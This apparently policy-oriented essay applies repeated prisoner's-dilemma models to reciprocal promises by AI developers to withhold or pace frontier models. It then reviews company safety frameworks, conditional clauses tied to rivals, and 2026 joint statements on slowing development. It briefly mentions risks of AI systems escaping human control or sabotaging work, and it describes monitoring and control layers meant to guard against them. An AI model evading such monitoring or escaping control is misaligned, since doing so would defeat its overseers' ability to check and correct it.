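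If the developers choose only once, A earns more by releasing, whether or not B releases. A earns 10 instead of 7 if B withholds, and 4 instead of 1 if B releases. B is in the same position. Both therefore release and earn 4 each, although each would have earned 7 if both had withheld. Any game with *T* > *R* > *P* > *S* has this structure, which game theorists call a prisoner's dilemma.

Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019), in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, use a similar table for companies that could gain time by spending less on safety. If A believes that B will cooperate with probability *p*, A should cooperate when

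*pR* + (1 − *p*)*S* > *pT* + (1 − *p*)*P*

In a prisoner's dilemma this is false for every *p*, so more trust alone cannot solve the problem. The payoffs have to change, or the developers have to interact again.

### Repeated decisions and delayed discovery

The developers choose again every month, so each can base its restraint on the other's past behaviour. The simplest such strategy is the grim trigger, which Game Theory 101's *Grim Trigger in the Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma* describes as cooperating until anyone defects and then defecting forever.

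Let *d* be the weight a developer gives to next month's profit compared with this month's. Withholding forever is then worth

*R* + *Rd* + *Rd*² + … = *R* ÷ (1 − *d*)

If A starts releasing and B discovers it after *k* months, A earns *T* for *k* months and *P* in every later month. That is worth

[*T*(1 − *d*ᵏ) + *Pd*ᵏ] ÷ (1 − *d*)

A does at least as well by keeping the promise if

*d*ᵏ ≥ (*T* − *R*) ÷ (*T* − *P*)

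With the invented profits, the right side is 3 ÷ 6 = 0.5. The same threshold appears in University of Georgia lecture slides, which use payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0. If *d* is 0.9 and B discovers a public release after one month, the left side is 0.9 and the promise holds. If A instead breaks a promise about training and B needs eight months to find the hidden run, the left side is 0.9⁸ ≈ 0.43 and A gains by cheating. With these numbers, the deal holds only if B discovers cheating within six months.

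The result for training depends heavily on *d*. With a weight of 0.9 a month, profit a year away counts for only 28 percent of its value today. That would be far too impatient for most businesses, but it may suit one whose products become outdated within months. With a weight of 0.98, the deal would survive a delay of 34 months. In *A Folk Theorem for Discounted Repeated Games*, Jackson, Leyton-Brown and Shoham give the same two requirements for cooperation in general. Players must observe what others do quickly enough, and they must value the future enough. *Cooperation Breakdown in LLM Agents Under Communication Delays* (2026) describes work by Friedman and colleagues in which players of a prisoner's dilemma could change their choice at any moment, and they cooperated more when they could react faster.

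*S* does not appear in the condition because A assumes that B is keeping the promise. If A has doubts, *S* matters a great deal. Suppose A thinks there is a probability *p* that B will withhold for as long as A does, and that otherwise B will release at once. A should then withhold if

*p* ≥ *L* ÷ (*L* + *G*)

where *L* = (*P* − *S*)(1 − *d*ᵏ) measures what A loses by trusting a cheat, and *G* = *R* − *T*(1 − *d*ᵏ) − *Pd*ᵏ measures what it gains by trusting an honest partner. If each side discovers a breach after one month, A needs to be only 11 percent sure of B. It needs to be 37 percent sure if discovery takes three months and 88 percent sure if it takes six.

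Askell and colleagues list five things that help cooperation: more trust, a larger reward when everyone cooperates, a smaller gain from cheating, a smaller loss from being cheated, and a worse outcome when everyone cheats. In the six-month case, raising *S* from 1 to 3 would lower the trust A needs from 88 to 71 percent. A government could raise *S* by compensating a company that withheld a model while its rival sold one. Liability law and fines mainly lower *T*. Askell and colleagues also warn that very fast progress could make the contest resemble a single decision, because one breach might give a company a lead that no later punishment could undo.

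### A comparable model from an outsider

A and B cannot control everyone. Suppose there is a chance *q* each month that somebody outside the deal publishes an equally capable model, after which A and B both earn *P* whatever they promised. A profit expected *n* months from now depends on no outsider having published by then, which has a probability of (1 − *q*)ⁿ. The months after the outsider's release are worth the same to a cheat and to an honest developer, so they cancel out. The condition keeps its form, with *d* replaced by *d*(1 − *q*):

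[*d*(1 − *q*)]ᵏ ≥ (*T* − *R*) ÷ (*T* − *P*)

With *q* = 0.1, the monthly weight falls from 0.9 to 0.81. The deal would survive a four-month delay at a monthly weight of 0.9, but at 0.81 the weight after four months is only 0.81⁴ ≈ 0.43, and the deal fails.

| Monthly chance of an outside release | Average wait for it | Longest detection delay the deal survives |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | No outsider | 6 months |
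| 5% | 20 months | 4 months |
| 10% | 10 months | 3 months |
| 20% | 5 months | 2 months |
| 40% | 2.5 months | 1 month |
| 45% | 2.2 months | None |

Patience helps much less once there is an outsider. The developers with a weight of 0.98 could tolerate a delay of 34 months without one, but can tolerate only five months if *q* is 0.1. The size of *q* depends on the open-weight lag, the time between a capability's first appearance in a closed model and its appearance in a downloadable one.

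A commitment not to release is harder to sustain when both sides know the date on which a third party will release an equal model than when that date is uncertain. Suppose A and B both know that a foreign company will publish such a model on December 1. From then on they will earn *P* whatever they do, so neither can punish the other for releasing in November, and both release in November. Because both will release in November anyway, neither can be punished for releasing in October, and the same reasoning applies to each earlier month back to the present. Game Theory 101 makes the general point that players defect from the start in a prisoner's dilemma of any known, finite length.

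Real developers might keep their commitments for some time, because each step of this argument requires a developer to be confident that its rival has reasoned the same way. They could also make a deal that covers both their current and next models. The outsider's release would then end only one round of a longer relationship, and a developer that cheated in November would risk losing its rival's cooperation on the next model.

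### Leads, larger groups and false alarms

A developer with a better model loses less if the deal collapses. If A is ahead, it might earn 6 when both release, while B earns 2. With the other payoffs unchanged, A's threshold rises to 3 ÷ 4 = 0.75, and A keeps its promise only if B would discover a breach within two months. B's threshold falls to 0.375, so B would keep its promise even if discovery took nine months. Inspectors should therefore watch the leader more closely, although the leader usually has more secrets to protect and more power to refuse inspection.

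Cheating can also create a lead that lasts after discovery, which is a particular problem for promises about training. If a secret training run earned A one extra unit every month from then on, the threshold would be 3 ÷ 5 = 0.6, and the deal would hold only if discovery took no more than four months. With three extra units a month, A would lose nothing when the deal ended, so even immediate discovery would not deter it. But a hidden model earns no sales revenue until the company releases it, so the calculation for the eight-month case overstates how quickly A would profit from such a breach.

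Each additional member of a deal is another company that might leave for reasons of its own, such as a new owner or a shortage of cash. Suppose there are five members and each of A's four partners has a 2.5 percent chance of leaving in any month:

1 − 0.975⁴ ≈ 0.10

This affects A about as much as an outsider with *q* = 0.1 would, and it reduces the longest tolerable delay from six months to three. A company that never joins counts as an outsider.

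False alarms have a similar effect under a grim trigger. If there is a 5 percent chance each month that one developer wrongly accuses the other and ends the deal, the longest tolerable delay falls to four months. Askell and colleagues note that agreements on responsible development may be too vague to make it clear who has broken them, and that a company can break one unintentionally. They recommend some forgiveness, so that an error doesn't start a cycle of distrust.

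One way to forgive is to suspend the deal for *n* months and then return to it. This still deters cheating if

(*T* − *R*)(1 − *d*ᵏ) ≤ (*R* − *P*)*d*ᵏ(1 − *d*ⁿ)

| Detection delay | Shortest suspension that deters cheating |
|---|---|
| 1 month | 2 months |
| 2 months | 3 months |
| 3 months | 5 months |
| 4 months | 8 months |
| 5 months | 12 months |
| 6 months | 21 months |
| 7 months or more | None is long enough |

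Quick discovery therefore allows mild punishments, so a mistake suspends cooperation for two months instead of ending it. The calculation assumes that both companies can withdraw their models when the suspension ends. Companies can withdraw hosted models, though doing so would be unpopular, but they cannot withdraw published weights.

Another precaution is to wait before reacting. *Games with Delays. A Frankenstein Approach* (2015) builds on a result by Fudenberg, Ishii and Kominers that players who receive evidence at different times can still cooperate if each waits for the longest possible delay before responding. By then, everyone has the same evidence. For two AI companies, this would prevent some wrongful retaliation, but the slowest method of inspection would determine *k* for every breach, including obvious ones.

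### Internal use and early access for defenders

Most release promises would let a developer keep using the withheld model internally, which makes the promise easier to keep. If internal use raises *R* from 7 to 8, the threshold falls to one third and the deal holds despite a delay of ten months. But such a promise also protects the public less, because the risks of internal use and theft remain.

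A deal that restricts release but not development may also become less stable over time, because each developer's internal models keep improving and the product it could suddenly put on the market becomes more valuable. If *T* grew to 13 while *R* stayed at 8, the threshold would be 5 ÷ 9 ≈ 0.56 and the tolerable delay would fall from ten months to five.

Developers can also give defenders a model before releasing it to the public. In *The Oracle's Gambit*, Landolt, Lorenz and colleagues (2026) model one laboratory that chooses when each side of a cyber conflict gets its new model. The defender has to find a flaw, write a patch, test it, ship it and wait for users to install it. The attacker only has to find the flaw and build a working attack, or work backwards from the published patch. If both get the model at once, the attacker keeps the advantage of having fewer steps. If neither gets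 it, neither gains. Giving only the defender early access creates a temporary gap in ability, and the laboratory decides how long to maintain that gap by weighing the defender's benefit against the income it loses by waiting.

Landolt and colleagues found that early access was best for both the defender and the laboratory across the range of abilities they tested. They got those abilities from a panel of language models, which is weak evidence for any exact waiting time. They also model only one laboratory. With two, B could close the gap by releasing its own model to everyone during A's waiting period. A reciprocal promise would protect that period, and A could earn something from defenders during it, which would raise *R*.

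### Dangers that developers share

In the invented payoffs, a developer profits from releasing alone even after counting the harm. This is plausible if the harm is a ransomware attack on a hospital, where most of the damage falls on other people, but less plausible if an AI system escapes human control, since a disaster on that scale could destroy the developer too.

Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, study that kind of danger. Two firms choose how fast to develop, from a complete stop to full speed, while safety measures improve at a fixed fraction *g* of full speed. If the more advanced firm gets ahead of safety measures, both firms risk a disaster that permanently ends their profits. They can race, or they can pace themselves so that their models advance no faster than safety measures.

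The outcome depends on three numbers. A firm's profit grows at rate *α* as its own technology advances and shrinks at rate *β* as its rival's does, and *λ* summarises the danger of racing. An equilibrium is a pattern of behaviour that neither firm would abandon by itself:

- Pacing is an equilibrium if *λ* ≥ (1 − *g*)(*α* − *β*).
- Racing is an equilibrium if *λ* ≤ (1 − *g*)*α*.

With *α* = 2, *β* = 1 and *g* = 0.5, firms can sustain pacing if *λ* is at least 0.5, and racing if it is at most 1. Between these values, either can happen, depending on what each firm expects of the other. Greater danger, faster progress in safety and more patience all favour pacing. In one example with *λ* = 0.9, a firm slightly ahead loses about 1.5 percent of its expected profit if it slows down while its rival keeps racing. If the rival also slows down once they are level, slowing down is the better choice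 for the leader. The leader therefore has to let its rival catch up first, which may be the hardest term for the leading company or country to accept.

Fudenberg and Koh then assume that each firm's progress stays hidden until it deploys a model. A firm that secretly speeds up during the delay before deployment gains a lead equal to the delay multiplied by (1 − *g*). If safety advances at half of full speed and the delay is eight months, the firm gains a lead of four months of full-speed work. At moderate levels of danger, pacing is possible only if the delay is below a critical length. At low levels, it is impossible even with a very short delay. At high levels, it is possible with any delay because racing is too dangerous even for a firm that expects to win. Fudenberg and Koh conclude that firms could benefit from letting an embedded evaluator reveal their internal progress.

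This result conflicts with what the simple model implies about training promises. If developers believe that a secret run could kill or ruin them, *T* may be lower than *R*, and they would keep a training promise even if nobody could check it. If they think the danger is small or that others will bear it, the promise will hold only if violations are detected quickly. Whether a training promise holds therefore depends largely on what company leaders believe about the danger and whether they can convince each other that they believe it.

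*Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) examines that problem in an earlier model, where firms that stop developing can never restart. When the danger is high, each firm wants to stop if the other does. If both see every decision immediately and know that the other is rational, they always stop at or before a predictable point. If news of a rival's decision arrives slowly enough, both may race until disaster, because a firm that stopped would fall too far behind before its rival noticed and stopped too. The delay needed for this can be long when the danger is extreme. In one example, where disaster arrives on average after one unit of time, endless racing becomes an equilibrium only if news takes more than 15 units.

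Faster news has a less predictable effect when firms distrust each other. *Racing to Ruin* also considers rivals who might be irrational and never stop. In an example where each firm thinks its rival has only about an 8 percent chance of being rational, two rational firms can agree to stop together if news takes longer than about 2.3 units of time. If news takes between about 0.6 and 2.3 units, that agreement fails because the delay is short enough for each firm to risk continuing until it has proof that the other has stopped. If news takes less than about 0.6 units, it becomes worthwhile to stop first and let the other follow. An inspection system only somewhat faster than the old one could therefore remove a reason to stop on the agreed day.

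Developers might not prefer joint restraint to joint release. In the game in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), each player receives a payoff of 2 a round if both develop unsafely and 1 if both develop safely. Over the whole race, each player's expected payoff is 59 if both are safe, and 68 multiplied by their chance of avoiding disaster if both are unsafe. Safety is better for both only if the risk of disaster exceeds about 13 percent. AI companies that earn more when they all release have no reason to make a reciprocal promise to restrict release unless they expect releasing to carry a comparable penalty.

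### Competitors and secrecy

The best-known model of an AI race suggests that some kinds of openness are dangerous. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a skill level, drawn at random between 0 and *μ*, and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. The team with the highest skill minus safety wins, and its chance of avoiding disaster equals its safety level. Enmity, also between 0 and 1, measures how much a team minds a rival winning. At 1, a team considers a rival's win as bad as a disaster.

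The formulas in the paper give the following chances of disaster when *μ* is 1, so that dropping every precaution helps a team as much as going from the lowest skill to the highest:

| Teams | Enmity | Nobody knows any team's skill | Each team knows only its own | Everyone knows everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 5 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
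| 5 | 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |

Less enmity reduces the danger in every row, and more teams increase it in these examples. Surprisingly, the danger is lowest when teams have no information, because a team that knows a rival is close behind will cut precautions to stay ahead.

This is compatible with the case for quick detection because the two involve different information. Armstrong and colleagues study knowledge of how capable each team is in a one-time race that somebody wins. A repeated promise requires knowledge of whether each team has kept it. An inspector could report that a company has not trained or released a forbidden model while keeping its test scores private, which would provide much of the benefit of openness with less of the danger. Fudenberg and Koh's embedded evaluator would also reveal progress. That helps in their model because a firm gains less from speeding up if its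 rival sees this and quickly starts racing too. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, teams choose their level of safety only once, so they cannot deter one another this way.

### Coordinated pausing

In 2023 Alaga and Schuett, in *Coordinated pausing*, worked out how developers could act together when one of them discovers a dangerous ability. Their plan has five steps:

1. Developers or outside evaluators test frontier models for dangerous abilities.
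2. If a model fails, its developer stops training and deploying it and similar models, restricts access to similar models already in use, and stops publishing related research.
3. The other developers learn of the failure and do the same with their own similar models.
4. The developer and outside experts study the ability and add safeguards.
5. Work resumes once the models meet a safety threshold, which might be stricter than the one that started the pause.

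The plan combines a release control with a development control and requires nothing of developers until a test fails. Participants would also have to keep the weights of frontier models private.

Alaga and Schuett compare four ways to organise this. Developers could pause voluntarily under public pressure, sign a contract with one another, hire the same auditor, or obey a law. They think a law should come eventually but find a shared auditor especially promising in the meantime. The auditor would apply the same tests to everyone, tell the other developers about a failure, and decide when they could resume. In the repeated game, this would shorten the detection delay and reduce false alarms.

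A contract could also include penalties. Alaga and Schuett worry that a company might pay and carry on, so they suggest linking the penalty to revenue. In the invented example, a single fine of about 10 units, equal to one month's profit from releasing alone, would be enough to deter a breach that took eight months to discover. It would not deter a company that expected never to be caught.

Competition law is a serious obstacle to reciprocal release commitments. Competitors that promise each other to withhold products are agreeing to restrict what they sell, which European law and the US Sherman Act may prohibit even if the purpose is safety. Alaga and Schuett suggest that companies make separate promises without discussing them, or communicate only through an auditor or regulator. Separate promises are legally safer but weaker, because each company has to guess what would make the others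 stop cooperating. An explicit legal exemption or a legal duty to pause would avoid the problem.

Developers could also exploit a pause. A leading company might trigger one dishonestly to hold back rivals, and a lagging company might do so to catch up. If companies kept improving their methods on small models, they could combine the improvements in one large run as soon as the pause ended, and the jump in ability might surprise regulators. Alaga and Schuett therefore want the restrictions to slow research into new abilities as well as deployment.

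They were less worried that China would catch up because they expected pauses to be short, American export controls to limit Chinese companies' access to chips, and fear of the Communist Party to discourage those companies from building frontier language models. The last reason is much weaker now that Chinese companies publish many of the strongest downloadable models. A long pause today would carry a much higher risk of an outside release than the short pauses they expected.

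### How an agreement should end

Every agreement that limits AI needs some way to end, and a poorly chosen one can undermine the agreement from the first day. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) considers a cap on training compute agreed by China and the members of NATO. It distinguishes conditions that loosen the cap from conditions that end the agreement. It also compares earlier treaties on nuclear and biological weapons, warships, climate and the ozone layer. None of them specifies when its purpose has been achieved and the treaty should lapse. Their exit terms mostly deal with members that want to leave early.

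An ideal condition would measure whether AI has become safe enough, but governments disagree about which dangers matter and how to measure them. A fixed date is easy to check but doesn't show whether AI is safe. Finke also expects developers to spend the last months before a fixed date preparing to speed up. A more serious problem may be that cooperation in the repeated game can break down long before a known end.

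Finke proposes an initial term of five years. During this time, a new organisation would propose conditions for loosening the cap, covering rogue AI, catastrophic misuse and severe damage to society. If members could not agree on the conditions by the end of the term, they could extend the agreement by two years or end it. The possibility of an extension gives them some reason to keep cooperating in the fifth year, though less than if they expected the agreement to last.

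A member could leave earlier because of extraordinary events, after giving four months' notice. Finke has in mind a country outside the agreement that gets enough chips to match the leaders. Nobody has built a frontier data centre in less than four months, so the members could respond before the newcomer finished its own. But such clauses have caused trouble before. The United States left the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in 2002, and many countries still reject North Korea's withdrawal from the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. If no outsider could realistically build frontier AI, Finke would leave the clause out.

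In the two-developer game, leaving the deal with notice is much less tempting than secretly breaching it. A developer that gives notice earns *R* until the deal ends and *P* afterwards, and never *T*. It has no reason to leave while the deal works, but it can leave legitimately once an outsider has made withholding pointless.

The notice period for a release promise could be far shorter than four months, because a company with a finished model can respond without building a new data centre. The promise could also lapse automatically when somebody publishes a comparable model. The developers would need to agree in advance on how to compare models, since a company eager to sell would readily call a weaker outside model equal to its own.

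## Written commitments by AI developers

The closest thing to a written reciprocal release commitment from frontier developers is a few clauses in their safety frameworks, the policies that set out what each company will do as its models become more dangerous. These clauses loosen or tighten a company's obligations depending on what its rivals do. In 2026, company leaders and employees also signed several joint statements about slowing down. Most of these texts leave open how anyone would discover a breach and how the other companies would respond.

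### Capability thresholds in company frameworks

Anthropic published the first such framework in September 2023, and 11 other companies had followed by early 2026, according to Williams and Freund's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis from the research organisation GovAI. The frameworks generally tie precautions to capability thresholds, but differ in whether those precautions apply to release, internal use or training.

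The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* covers biological and chemical weapons, hacking, and the ability to improve AI itself, with two thresholds for each. A model with "High" capability makes an existing danger significantly worse, for example by automating attacks on reasonably well-defended networks. A model with "Critical" capability creates a new kind of danger, for example by finding and exploiting unknown flaws in many hardened systems without human help. OpenAI counts only harms involving thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, a much higher bar than SB 53 sets.

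OpenAI's High threshold mainly restricts release. OpenAI must have adequate safeguards before it deploys a model that reaches the threshold, and must protect the model's weights while developing it. If a model reaches High for hacking, OpenAI must also have safeguards against misalignment before employees use it on a large scale. Reaching High for AI research triggers only security controls.

The Critical threshold in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework restricts development. OpenAI promises safeguards during training whether or not it plans to release the model, and it promises to "halt further development" until it has specified which safeguards would be sufficient. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critique of the 2025 text, pointed out that the response to Critical capability was still unspecified. OpenAI can end the halt by writing those standards itself, without outside approval.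 A group of OpenAI leaders advises on each decision, top management makes it, and a board committee oversees it.

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy used to work similarly. It required stricter precautions at each level and implied that Anthropic would stop if those precautions weren't ready. Version 3.0, which took effect on February 24, 2026, separates what Anthropic will do regardless of its rivals from what it recommends for the whole industry. Williams and Freund list the commitments that don't depend on rivals. For models that could help with chemical or biological weapons, Anthropic will maintain its existing ASL-3 protections, which include filters, access controls and security for the weights. At a threshold for sabotage by the model itself, it will describe the model's abilities and how it monitors them. At a threshold for automated AI research, it will pursue goals from a public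 list that it calls ambitious but not binding.

A model would cross that last threshold if it could compress two years of AI progress, at the average pace of 2018 to 2024, into one. OpenAI's Critical threshold for self-improvement includes a fivefold speed-up over 2024, sustained for several months. A model would therefore probably cross Anthropic's threshold first, but that would oblige the company to do much less. A model that could break into hardened systems would cross a threshold at OpenAI but apparently none at Anthropic. Version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy dropped the older policy's references to cyber operations, and the changes listed in the company's *Risk Report* (2026) for August concern other subjects.

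The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework requires an internal body to accept a written safety case before general release of a model that has reached a "critical capability level". It also requires this review for large-scale internal use of models that could greatly speed up AI research. Meta's February 2025 framework places more limits on development. Under it, Meta would not release a high-risk model, and promised to "stop development" of a critical-risk model that it could not make safe. Senator Bernie Sanders later quoted this promise.

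Meta's definition of critical risk weakens that promise, because it covers only models that make possible a catastrophe that would otherwise be impossible. If a rival's model already offers the same help, Meta's model may not qualify. In August 2025, xAI instead set numerical limits for release, such as a requirement that the model answer fewer than one in 20 restricted questions about biological weapons. Outsiders can repeat such a test on a public model, but it measures the model's safeguards and not its underlying ability, which matters most if someone steals the weights.

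| Company and version | Release | Internal use | Continued training |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, April 2025 | Safeguards at High | Misalignment safeguards for large-scale use of High hacking models | Halt at Critical until OpenAI has set standards |
| Anthropic, version 3 | ASL-3 protections for chemical and biological risks | Regular reports cover models riskier than the public ones | No required halt, except possibly while Anthropic leads |
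| Google DeepMind, September 2025 | Accepted safety case at a critical level | Same review for models that could greatly speed up AI research | Stronger security for the weights; no automatic halt |
| Meta, February 2025 | None at high risk | Small research team only | Stop at critical risk if Meta cannot reduce it |
| xAI, August 2025 | Limits on scores in safeguard tests | No comparable threshold | No comparable threshold |

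Companies mostly judge their own compliance. In October 2024 Anthropic (2026) reported several small breaches of its own policy, including finishing one round of tests three days late. It then lengthened the interval between rounds from three months to six, to avoid rushed testing. Anthropic deserves credit for disclosing a delay that outsiders were unlikely to notice, but the change also shows how easily a company can rewrite a rule it has broken.

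Thresholds that are burdensome to reach also give a company a reason not to notice that it has reached them. On February 10, 2026, Anthropic decided that its model Claude Opus 4.6 had not reached the policy's threshold for automating entry-level research, but acknowledged that this was getting harder to rule out with confidence. Two weeks later, Anthropic removed that threshold in version 3.0 of the policy. It cited this kind of incentive as a reason for the rewrite.

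### OpenAI's changes in 2026

In May 2026 OpenAI published a separate document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to comply with SB 53 and the EU AI Act. It left the High and Critical thresholds in place. Anthropic also keeps its legal compliance document separate from its main policy. A regulator who wanted to punish either company for breaking its best-known promises would therefore first have to show that the company's compliance document contains them.

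The first serious test of the Critical threshold came on August 7, when OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out Critical hacking ability in its coming model Astra. It tightened security, monitored every use of Astra as an agent, and paused work on the model that did not yet meet the new requirements, while other work continued. Sanders then wrote to the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta, quoting their old promises to stop and demanding that they keep them. Mowshowitz's *The Pacing of the Frontier*, which reprints the letter, praises the precautions but notes that OpenAI wasn't interested in an extended pause.

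Whether OpenAI broke its promise depends on whether the new controls amounted to the missing Critical standard. The company presented them as the controls needed to develop Astra safely, so it could argue that it met the condition for ending a halt almost as soon as the halt was due. A reader who took "halt further development" to mean a stop of some length would disagree. The 2025 text supports the company's reading better than its critics' reading, which is a weakness in the text.

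On August 18 OpenAI promised to revise the framework to cover both training and deployment. It had apparently not published a revised version by the end of November, so the 2026 revision so far consists of rules announced in separate posts. The largest change is that more rules apply before release, such as the safety review before internal use. OpenAI is also working on a framework to codify its safety documentation for training runs. Sam Altman, its chief executive, said in September that the older frameworks had focused on deploying finished models and neglected what happens during development, according to Free Press Journal's *'We Are Unapologetically On Team Humanity'*.

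The August rules also require monitoring of all reinforcement learning and testing in which models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol use tools. The system should raise an alert within 30 minutes of flagging worrying activity. For the most serious alerts, staff are expected to pause the work if they cannot establish within another 30 minutes that the alarm was false. OpenAI estimates that monitoring adds about 20 percent to the computation needed for the model use it covers. A rival that skipped monitoring would save the money spent on that extra computation, and outsiders could not easily tell.

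### Clauses that depend on rivals

Under OpenAI's 2025 framework, if the company can rigorously confirm that another developer has released a High or Critical system without comparable safeguards, it may "adjust accordingly the level of safeguards" that it requires in that area. It must first judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and it must announce the change publicly. It must also keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's and share information to support that claim.

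Fortune (2025) reported that experts were split over the new framework, and took the clause to mean that OpenAI would consider releasing even a critical-risk model if a rival had released a similar one. Under the previous framework, OpenAI would not release any model above "medium" risk. The clause is slightly narrower than Fortune's summary, because it lowers the safeguards OpenAI requires of itself but does not expressly permit any release. The difference may be small in practice, since missing safeguards are the main obstacle to a release. OpenAI has announced no change to the clause, so it probably still applies. The August 2026 training rules contain no similar exception.

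Williams and Freund describe two changes to Anthropic's clause. The 2023 policy allowed the company to loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", such as a clearly bad actor scaling up so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent. The second version, from October 2024, required only that a competitor had passed, or was about to pass, one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent precautions. If Anthropic loosened its restrictions on that basis, it would also make the case to the US government for regulation.

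Before version 3.0, Anthropic started from a high standard that it could lower if rivals did not match it. It now starts from a lower standard and will raise it if rivals raise theirs or if it has a clear lead. City AM's *Anthropic ditches AI safety policy to keep up with OpenAI* reports that the pledge to pause no longer applies if Anthropic believes that it does not lead its competitors. The company will also make a significant effort to match a competitor's precautions if it has strong evidence that they work better and the cost is comparable.

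Later revisions have kept the conditional approach. Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in force since July 8, still has an appendix of commitments related to competitors. Version 3.1 had clarified that Anthropic remains free to pause development whenever it thinks this appropriate, even if the policy does not require it. In November Anthropic activated part of the policy, according to a Financial Times report summarised in Techkoll's *Anthropic har aktiverat en del av sitt säkerhetsramverk inför börsintroduktionen* (2026). At the same time, the Future of Life Institute, a campaign group, was attacking the company for racing towards AI that can build its own successors.

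Google wrote in 2025 that its adoption of some protections might likewise depend on whether other developers adopted similar ones. At least three of the leading companies have now said publicly that their restraint depends partly on what other developers do.

### Realism, or an exit that any rival can open

Defenders of these clauses argue that if one company stops alone, a less careful one will take the lead. Anthropic adds that if it stopped, it would lose the ability to do safety research on the most advanced models. An Anthropic executive quoted in Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* saw no sense in unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead". Holden Karnofsky, who led the work on version 3.0, points out in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that earlier versions always accounted for rivals that made no similar commitments. He accepts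 that Anthropic was responsible for the impression that it had bound itself to pause.

Williams and Freund reacted negatively at first but came to agree with much of this view. They had already doubted that Anthropic would ever pause. If it had kept the pledge and then used the escape clause, it would have had a reason to argue that its model added little risk, even if that wasn't true. They prefer an open change of policy with regular Risk Reports, in which Anthropic can call the industry's overall risk unacceptable while still going ahead. If such a decision relies on a comparison with rivals' models, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body meant to represent the public interest in the company's governance, must approve the report.

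They still see the loss of the pledge as a drawback, because a pause by a leading company would have been a far more credible warning than a paragraph in a report and might have pushed governments to act. They also worried that other companies would use the change as an excuse to weaken their own promises. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* concludes more bluntly that there are now "no commitments, only statements of intent", though he too finds this better than pretending otherwise.

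On the more worrying reading, any one rival can free all the others from their original commitments. Suppose three developers with safeguards that rate 9, 7 and 3 out of 10 have adopted OpenAI's clause, and the third releases a High model. The first two may then lower their safeguards to just above 3. They can go no lower because the clause requires them to stay more protective than the third, but the least careful company has still set the standard for all three.

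OpenAI's condition about overall risk should prevent this, but each company applies it only to its own release. If one reckless release creates a certain amount of risk and five others each add a tenth as much, each of the five companies can call its own contribution small, although together they have increased the risk by half. A company can restore its safeguards when a rival withdraws a hosted model, but if the rival has published the weights of a model without safeguards, that model will remain available and companies can always cite it to justify weaker safeguards.

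Anthropic's clause has a different weakness in that it applies only while the company is ahead. If Anthropic has a three-month lead and the safety work takes six months, its rivals catch up halfway through and the obligation lapses. Anthropic also has to judge whether it is ahead without seeing what its rivals use internally, and when in doubt it has a commercial reason to decide that it isn't. In the two-developer game, the leader had the stronger incentive to break a promise, so a pledge that applies only to the leader places the obligation on the company that is hardest to deter from breaking it.

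The argument from competition is strongest when the danger falls mainly on other people. Geoffrey Irving, a safety researcher quoted in *The Pacing of the Frontier*, denies that the laboratories are in a prisoner's dilemma. He thinks the situation is now so dangerous that a laboratory would be right to stop capabilities research even if the others continued, and that doing so would make it easier for them to stop too. Mowshowitz did not go that far, but was much less sure than he had been two weeks earlier. If Irving is right about the danger, the clauses excuse companies from doing something in their own interest.

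The clauses would be more useful if they specified a date or event that restores the old standard. A reciprocal commitment also needs a test for what counts as a comparable model, and someone other than the interested company to apply it. OpenAI's clause sets a high standard of evidence and requires publication, which is more than most of the joint statements of 2026 do. Neither company lets an outsider decide whether the condition has been met.

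### The pacing letter, the September statements and the White House Accord

On July 28, 2026, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed an open letter called "Pacing the Frontier". They asked the US government to support an international effort to build the means of deliberately slowing automated AI development. They did not ask for an immediate slowdown. Dean Ball, a policy writer who signed it, had in mind a temporary slowdown to a rate still much faster than today's. Drake Thomas of Anthropic, who put the chance of an outcome about as bad as extinction at roughly 40 percent, wanted the extra time for outside audits and better tools to see inside models, among other things. The letter does not commit any company to anything, but it is evidence that many people who work on these systems think their employers may need to slow down and do not yet have the means to do so.

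In September, the chief executives began using the same language. In the first part of *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei called for the industry to slow down. Altman agreed publicly and supported access for independent evaluators. The Tribune's *Human control must set limits on superintelligence, says OpenAIs Sam Altman* reports that Altman later told the UN Security Council that nobody should train an AI system without a strong case that it will remain under human control. Satya Nadella of Microsoft also welcomed "deliberate pacing".

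These statements promised little that an outsider could check. Altman stressed that pacing did not mean stopping, and he gave no rate, date or level of ability. His most concrete commitment was that OpenAI would write a safety case before each reinforcement learning run that it expected to make a model much more capable. An evaluator inside the company could confirm that the document existed, but OpenAI decides which runs qualify. Altman also wrote that no amount of American competitive pressure should justify recklessness. That is hard to reconcile with the 2025 clause on rivals, unless OpenAI's three conditions are strict enough that using the clause would never be reckless. According to The Tribune, The Washington Post later reported that OpenAI and Anthropic had continued to release advanced models. This broke no commitment, since neither company had promised to stop.

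The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, signed on September 29, is more specific. Infosecurity Magazine lists the signatories as President Trump and executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia. Its two pages describe four layers of control for companies that train and deploy frontier models:

1. Internal controls monitor what models can do and whether they behave as intended, during training as well as deployment, and prevent them from breaking into other systems.
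2. An internal team checks that these controls work and that the company repairs any faults.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses the same controls.
4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from all of these people and makes sure that the company acts on them.

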